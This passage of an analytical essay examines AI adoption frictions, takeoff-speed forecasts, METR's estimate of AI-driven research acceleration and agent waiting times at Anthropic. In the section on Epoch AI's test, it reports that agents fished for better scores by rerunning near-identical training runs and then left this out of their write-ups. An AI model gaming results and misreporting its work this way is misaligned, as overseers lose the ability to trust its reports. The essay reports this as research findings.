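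Even so, Patel is probably right about most of the gap. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI company could train a model for this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's job includes many other small tasks like it. A new colleague would learn them from a few corrections. Missing training examples look like a friction when a model needs a new set for each laboratory, but a model that could learn as the colleague does wouldn't need them. What counts as a friction therefore depends on how well AI can learn on the job, and Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to do that as well as people do.

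We can't tell from slow uptake alone whether friction or capability is to blame. Suppose an analyst costs $100,000 a year, and it costs $60,000 to approve, set up and explain an AI system that does part of the job. A firm that wants its money back within a year will turn down a system that does 40% of the work but accept one that does 90%, even though the friction is the same. It would also accept the weaker system if the friction were halved. This is a reason to expect frictions that are simply costs to matter less as AI improves, even if nobody reduces them.

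### New firms and old ones

If established companies are slow to reorganise, competitors may take their customers. Second Thoughts mentions nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. New factories adopted electric motors more readily than old ones, and younger businesses lost less from adopting industrial AI.

There is little direct evidence about AI. Amodei told Patel that start-ups adopt a new Anthropic product many months before a large company that sells food. In the Census figures, large firms are ahead of small ones, but most small firms aren't new, and a start-up is unlike a plumbing business of the same size. A survey that separated firms by age would be better evidence than one that separated them by size.

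New firms also take time to grow. If insurers built around AI started with 1% of the market and doubled their share every two years, they would need more than 11 years to reach half. Doubling every year would cut that to just under six. Established firms would presumably react before then, so the threat of losing customers to the new firms could matter more than the new firms' own sales.

Established firms have advantages to defend, such as customers who know them. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models service firms whose teams of specialists work with AI and sell better work than rivals who only resell AI output, partly because the specialists check the work and take responsibility for it. This advantage is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and it will shrink if customers come to trust the AI. It is likely to last longest in law, medicine and finance, where new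 firms also need a licence and have to follow the same rules as established ones.

### Rules and politics

Rules matter most to the economist Eli Dourado. In 2023 Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, went through four large industries and asked what was holding each one back:

- In housing it was mainly local limits on building. Estate agents also still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes, although the internet had made it easy to look at listings.
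- Energy projects faced years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the US government had opposed cutting even one person from the crews of freight trains.
- In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry itself.

Computers and the internet solved none of these problems, and Dourado saw no reason why AI would. He was sure that AI would disrupt the media, but media are only about 2% of world output. As with software, even infinite productivity in such a small sector would add little to total output.

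A builder who wants to put up flats where the council allows only houses is still bound by the rule, however much AI saves him on the plans. Dourado's obstacles therefore differ from the $60,000 set-up cost, which the benefits of a good enough system can outweigh. AI could prepare a planning application in an afternoon, but it could help the neighbours write their objections just as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar contests in legal services, where AI could help both sides file more. They also mention American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of this are obvious.

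Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard all these limits as a mistake. The medical-records company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to keep people in control of AI, so their forecast is partly a recommendation. They also say that it doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, which matters because one of their predictions about AI's abilities may prove wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots was level with ten professional forecasters, after trailing them badly in 2025.

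One reply to Dourado is that growth doesn't need all of the big industries. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, argued that the semiconductor industry could become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year. An industry that makes up 0.5% of the economy and grows at that rate adds 0.15 percentage points to growth. To add three points, it would have to make up 10% of the economy, which would take about 13 years if everything else grew by 3% a year. This is arithmetically possible, but customers would have to keep spending a rising share of their income on chips, which American businesses have not done with computers since about 2000.

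Dourado's point is strongest for housing and energy, where a public body must approve a project before it can go ahead. It is weaker for office work in these industries. An estate agency or a hospital's billing department can adopt AI without a change in the law, and many have.

### Which frictions AI can reduce

AI can reduce the four kinds of friction by very different amounts, and the amount also varies within each kind.

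| Friction | Work that agents can take over | Work left for people | Likely reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Connecting systems, moving records, writing instructions | Agreeing on new roles, retraining, altering buildings | Large for software, small for the rest |
| Hygiene | Correcting records, updating small programs, listing who has access to what | Deciding who should have access, physical cleaning | Large for data |
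| Convenience | Finding the background to a task, choosing the right model | Saying what they want, checking the result | Large for set-up, moderate for checking |
| Ownership | Measuring who gains, drafting contracts | Sharing the gain, paying for mistakes | Small |

In the earlier example of a ten-minute task, an agent that found the background itself would save the worker five minutes instead of one.

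A second AI model can do some of the checking. With the costs used earlier in Lijo's formula, a reviewing model that caught four errors in five would lower the error rate from 10% to 2% and the worker's best checking time from about 12 minutes to four. But two models with similar training are likely to miss some of the same errors. If the reviewer caught only half of the errors, the worker would still need to check for about nine minutes. The firm also needs somebody other than the models being tested to measure how many errors get past both.

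AI can't pay damages or lose a licence, so however rare its mistakes become, a company still has to accept liability for them, as the maker of the eye-screening software did.

AI might help more with divided gains than the table suggests. In the soccer-ball workshops of Sialkot, a cheap camera and software could have counted the panels cut from each sheet, so owners wouldn't have had to rely on the cutters to tell them what the new die saved. The owners would still have had to offer the cutters part of the saving, and the cutters might well have objected to the camera.

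## What frictions do to takeoff speed

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress or economic growth becomes much faster than before, partly because AI speeds up its own development. An *economic takeoff* and a *research takeoff* need not happen together. An economic takeoff depends on how fast AI spreads through hospitals, insurers, shops and building sites, so adoption frictions slow it directly. A research takeoff depends on how fast AI speeds up AI research, which could happen inside a few companies that build the models, use them all day, and don't need a billing code or a customer's approval to do so.

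Adoption affects the speed of AI research mainly through money. AI companies pay for computing power out of sales and investment, so research would slow down if customers were slow enough to adopt. But sales have recently grown faster than forecasters expected, and investors can fund years of research before most customers have reorganised their work. A research takeoff could therefore come before widespread adoption, leaving AI able to do nearly all office work while most offices still work much as they do today.

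### Davidson's framework

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) tried to estimate how long a takeoff would last. He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them.

In the framework, AI's abilities depend on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute, as a second data centre of the same size would. The length of the takeoff is then

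years = gap in effective compute ÷ growth in effective compute per year

with both measured in factors of ten. Suppose AI that can do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. That is four factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI gets good enough after two years to double the pace of progress, the last two factors of ten take one year instead of two, and the takeoff lasts three.

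Davidson forecast a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers adjust the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

Davidson measures takeoff speed by what AI *could* do, so a clinic that waits three years for a billing code doesn't change when the interval starts or ends. This makes the framework a poor guide to when patients will benefit, but a reasonable way to study the research loop on its own. Its weakness is that the starting point is hard to identify, because people can count the firms that use AI, but nobody has a reliable count of the tasks it could readily do.

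### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

The best recent evidence on the research loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as measured by an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

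The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

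The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days. It had already changed them in April, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little.

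In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before November, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

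The group estimates that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Several simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in straight lines gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the group allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Extending staff members' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The group's main model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

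The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company. The February date is particularly fragile. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The surviving histories therefore come from the tail of a model that had just failed, for reasons the group couldn't establish. Still, the model was too cautious, as most AI forecasts have been lately.

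### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and the reasons show where a bottleneck could still slow the research loop.

Researchers mostly improve algorithms, while growth in training compute comes from buying chips. Suppose algorithms and chips each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units without buying chips any faster, algorithms have to contribute three, triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to contribute two units and chips one, doubling the total to six requires five units from algorithms, 2.5 times their earlier rate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

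Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when research speeds up. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally say about twelve times, but METR's first coding trial gives reason to doubt self-reports like these.

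The square root amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. The growth models use values below 1 for tasks across the economy. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double algorithmic progress, because they would always be waiting for experiments. Labour alone could not then produce a speed-up of two to three times. So either labour replaces experiments more easily than one task replaces another in the wider economy, or AI has also helped Anthropic get more out of each experiment, or METR's estimate is too high.

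METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Agents that wait for people at Anthropic

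Anthropic should be the company most likely to be free of adoption frictions. It makes Claude, benefits from it and is responsible for it, so ownership friction is slight. Its staff know the tool well, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

In October 2026 Wilmers and colleagues published their study of Anthropic's workforce, based on employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that software engineers' code commits had risen fivefold in six months. But commits overstate the gain, as Anthropic has said of its earlier figures for merged code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that the company also accepts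 that more code doesn't mean better code or more business, but has seen no drop in quality.

Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, that means 20 minutes of work and 80 of waiting. If the wait stays the same, an agent ten times as fast would finish the session in 82 minutes, 1.22 times as fast as before, and even an infinitely fast agent would make it only 1.25 times as fast. Removing the wait without speeding up the agent would make the session five times as fast.

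This limit applies to one session, but an employee can run many. Suppose each session needs 20 minutes of an agent's work and 10 minutes of a person's attention. An employee who handles one session at a time finishes 16 in an eight-hour day. With three or more open at once, the employee is always busy and finishes 48, although no session ends sooner. With ten open, each session takes 100 minutes, and its agent spends 80 of those waiting, mostly in a queue behind the other nine. The 80% wait can therefore be a sign that people have more agents than they can attend to. An idle agent costs little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

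A faster agent helps an employee who is already busy all day even less than the 1.25 suggests. The employee can handle at most 48 sessions a day however fast the agents are, but that limit doubles to 96 if each session needs five minutes of attention instead of ten. In the single session, halving the wait from 80 minutes to 40 would let faster agents reach up to 2.5 times the original speed, instead of 1.25.

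The limit also doesn't apply to agents that run unattended. The 80% figure covers interactive sessions, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), and the six-to-one ratio excludes fully autonomous agents. But unattended agents also spend time waiting, as Blahunka (2026) found in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* by timing a night in which one Claude agent managed others that built 11 features for a phone app. The model worked for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, and much of the rest went on running tests and builds. An infinitely fast model would have finished the run about 1.35 times as fast. After Blahunka made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This evidence comes from one developer's app, but a company can buy more test machines much more easily than it can find more human attention.

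Trying to reduce the demands on their attention has become work in itself for Anthropic's staff. The share of their interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as managing agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%, and was 29% in the infrastructure group. One engineer said that agents ask for trivial and urgent help in the same tone. Some employees have an agent that sorts other agents' requests, which would help with this. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

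People can't keep up with their agents by reading faster. At 250 words a minute, someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, so 40 hours of reading would cover about 9% of it. Much of that output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but the gap means that people already trust most of what the agents do, or at least let it pass.

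Only some of this waiting is friction. People would have to decide what to work on even if the agents never made mistakes, whereas more reliable agents would spend less time waiting for their work to be checked. So the AI companies do face friction, but they have been able to work around it much faster than a hospital can.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

How far people can step back depends on whether agents can do research, and report it honestly, on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. Their work was compared with a recent method, developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen that method and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to come up with ideas, write the code,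 run experiments and decide what to try next.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached at most 35% of the human method's gain, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's notes described this as fishing, but its write-up hardly mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them.

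Newer models had probably seen the human method in training. They did better but still fell short of it, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, found something similar in two case studies, where agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected the results. The essay argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

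These results don't contradict METR's. At Anthropic, people still supply much of the judgement while agents do most of the programming, which can double the pace of research even if no agent can run a project alone. The test matters more for the last step, when people are no longer involved in the research at all. A company that can't trust its agents' write-ups has to keep checking them, so dishonest reporting could delay that step even after the agents' ideas are good enough. Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and its results will date quickly. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current models automate each one. Repeating those ratings would show which tasks lag behind.

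### Chips, power and robots

A research takeoff could run for a while on better algorithms alone, with the supply of chips growing at its usual pace. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model of Davidson's gives superintelligence in about a year if such a takeoff is possible. If experiments are the bottleneck, it isn't possible, and the research takeoff has to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

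Physical expansion brings workflow and ownership frictions back. A new data centre may need a power line. The AI company benefits, while the utility's other customers may pay part of the cost and people along the route get pylons. Those people can object and delay the line by years, and a better model doesn't change what they stand to lose. An AI company can also decide in an afternoon that its own staff will use a new tool, but it can't make a county council adopt one.

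Most physical work also needs machines that don't exist in large numbers. Jones separates cognitive tasks, which need only AI, from physical tasks, which need AI and advanced robots. Suppose robots do the work of 100,000 people at first and their number doubles every year. They would do the work of 50 million people after nine years, or after four and a half years if their number doubled every six months. Superhuman engineers could design a better robot in a week, but somebody would still have to build the factories for it, mine the materials, and find out whether a joint wears out after two years of use.

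Each site must then pay for its own redesign, as factory owners did when they adopted electric motors. A hospital that buys robots to move patients may need wider doors and lifts, and a rule about who is responsible if a robot drops a patient. Established firms would rather wait until their current equipment wears out. Robotaxis suggest that a physical technology can spread despite these frictions when it saves enough labour on each use, although they drive on existing roads.

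AI can speed up some physical work before robots arrive by guiding people who lack the skill, as it did for the students who scanned hearts with UltraSight's guidance software. This needs only a cheap device and a willing person, so it should spread faster than robots, though it raises output by less.

### Why harm may come sooner than benefit

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is somebody who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

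Consider an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that

output = 10 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

If output depends on ten tasks and equals 1 when everyone does one unit of each, making one task ten times as productive raises output by 10%. Cutting that task to a tenth lowers output by 47%, and stopping it altogether reduces output to zero. Raising output tenfold therefore requires improving all ten tasks, but someone who wants to do damage can pick the easiest one to disrupt.

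Adoption frictions make the difference bigger. An attacker owns the asset and the gain and doesn't intend to answer for the harm, so no claims manager, insurer or court has to agree. Attackers also need less reliability. A bank wouldn't let an agent make payments if it got only 1% of them right, but a hacker whose agent succeeds that often has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and failed attempts may cost very little. Defenders face hygiene friction because they have to install each repair on their own systems. An AI company can find a flaw in a program overnight, but thousands of firms then have to update it, and some will take months.

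The formula exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it leaves out backups. Real economies have backup systems, rival suppliers and people who can do things by hand for a while. If a country's payment system failed completely for a week and all output stopped, the country would lose about 2% of a year's output, a severe but temporary loss. Attackers also face frictions when an attack needs physical work. Making a virus takes a laboratory, materials and someone with the skill to work with them, and AI advice removes only part of that obstacle. Jones's asymmetry is therefore strongest for attacks on software and weaker for physical attacks. A pandemic would be the worst exception, since a single successful attack could do lasting damage worldwide.

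### Timing for research, office work and physical work

For AI research, frictions should delay the expected date by months, not years. METR measured the pace of progress at a company whose staff already spend their days answering agents, so the doubling already reflects their limited attention, and slowing it further would count that friction twice. The remaining friction is the time a company would need to trust agents enough to stop checking them, and Epoch AI's test gives good reason to expect some delay there. If the AI Futures Project is right about the models' abilities, its date of 2027 might become 2028. A larger delay would have to come from scarce computing power for experiments, models that turn out not to be good enough at research, or a deliberate decision to slow down.

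Office work should follow later, with a lag that varies a lot between firms. Current models still can't do the whole job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65%. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

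Suppose faster research brings forward the date when AI can do all office work from 2032 to 2028. If the main friction is a fixed delay of three years, widespread use also moves forward four years, from 2035 to 2031. If firms can reorganise only so much each year, widespread use moves forward by much less. The fixed delay seems the more realistic assumption, because AI that good could do most of the reorganising itself. AI would then take over large parts of office work in the early 2030s, starting with programming and probably ending with work that needs a licensed person's signature. Productivity figures would be a poor early warning, since they could still look ordinary in the year when AI became able to do the work.

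Physical work will take the longest to automate, and faster AI research would shorten that wait the least. It would bring forward the design of good robots, perhaps by years, but construction, permits and replacing old equipment would take up most of the time after that. In the example above, even if robots worked well by 2030 and their number doubled every year, they wouldn't do the work of 50 million people until 2039, and that excludes delays at sites that have to rebuild their doors. Warehouses and new factories should automate years before homes and hospitals, because one owner controls the building and keeps the savings.
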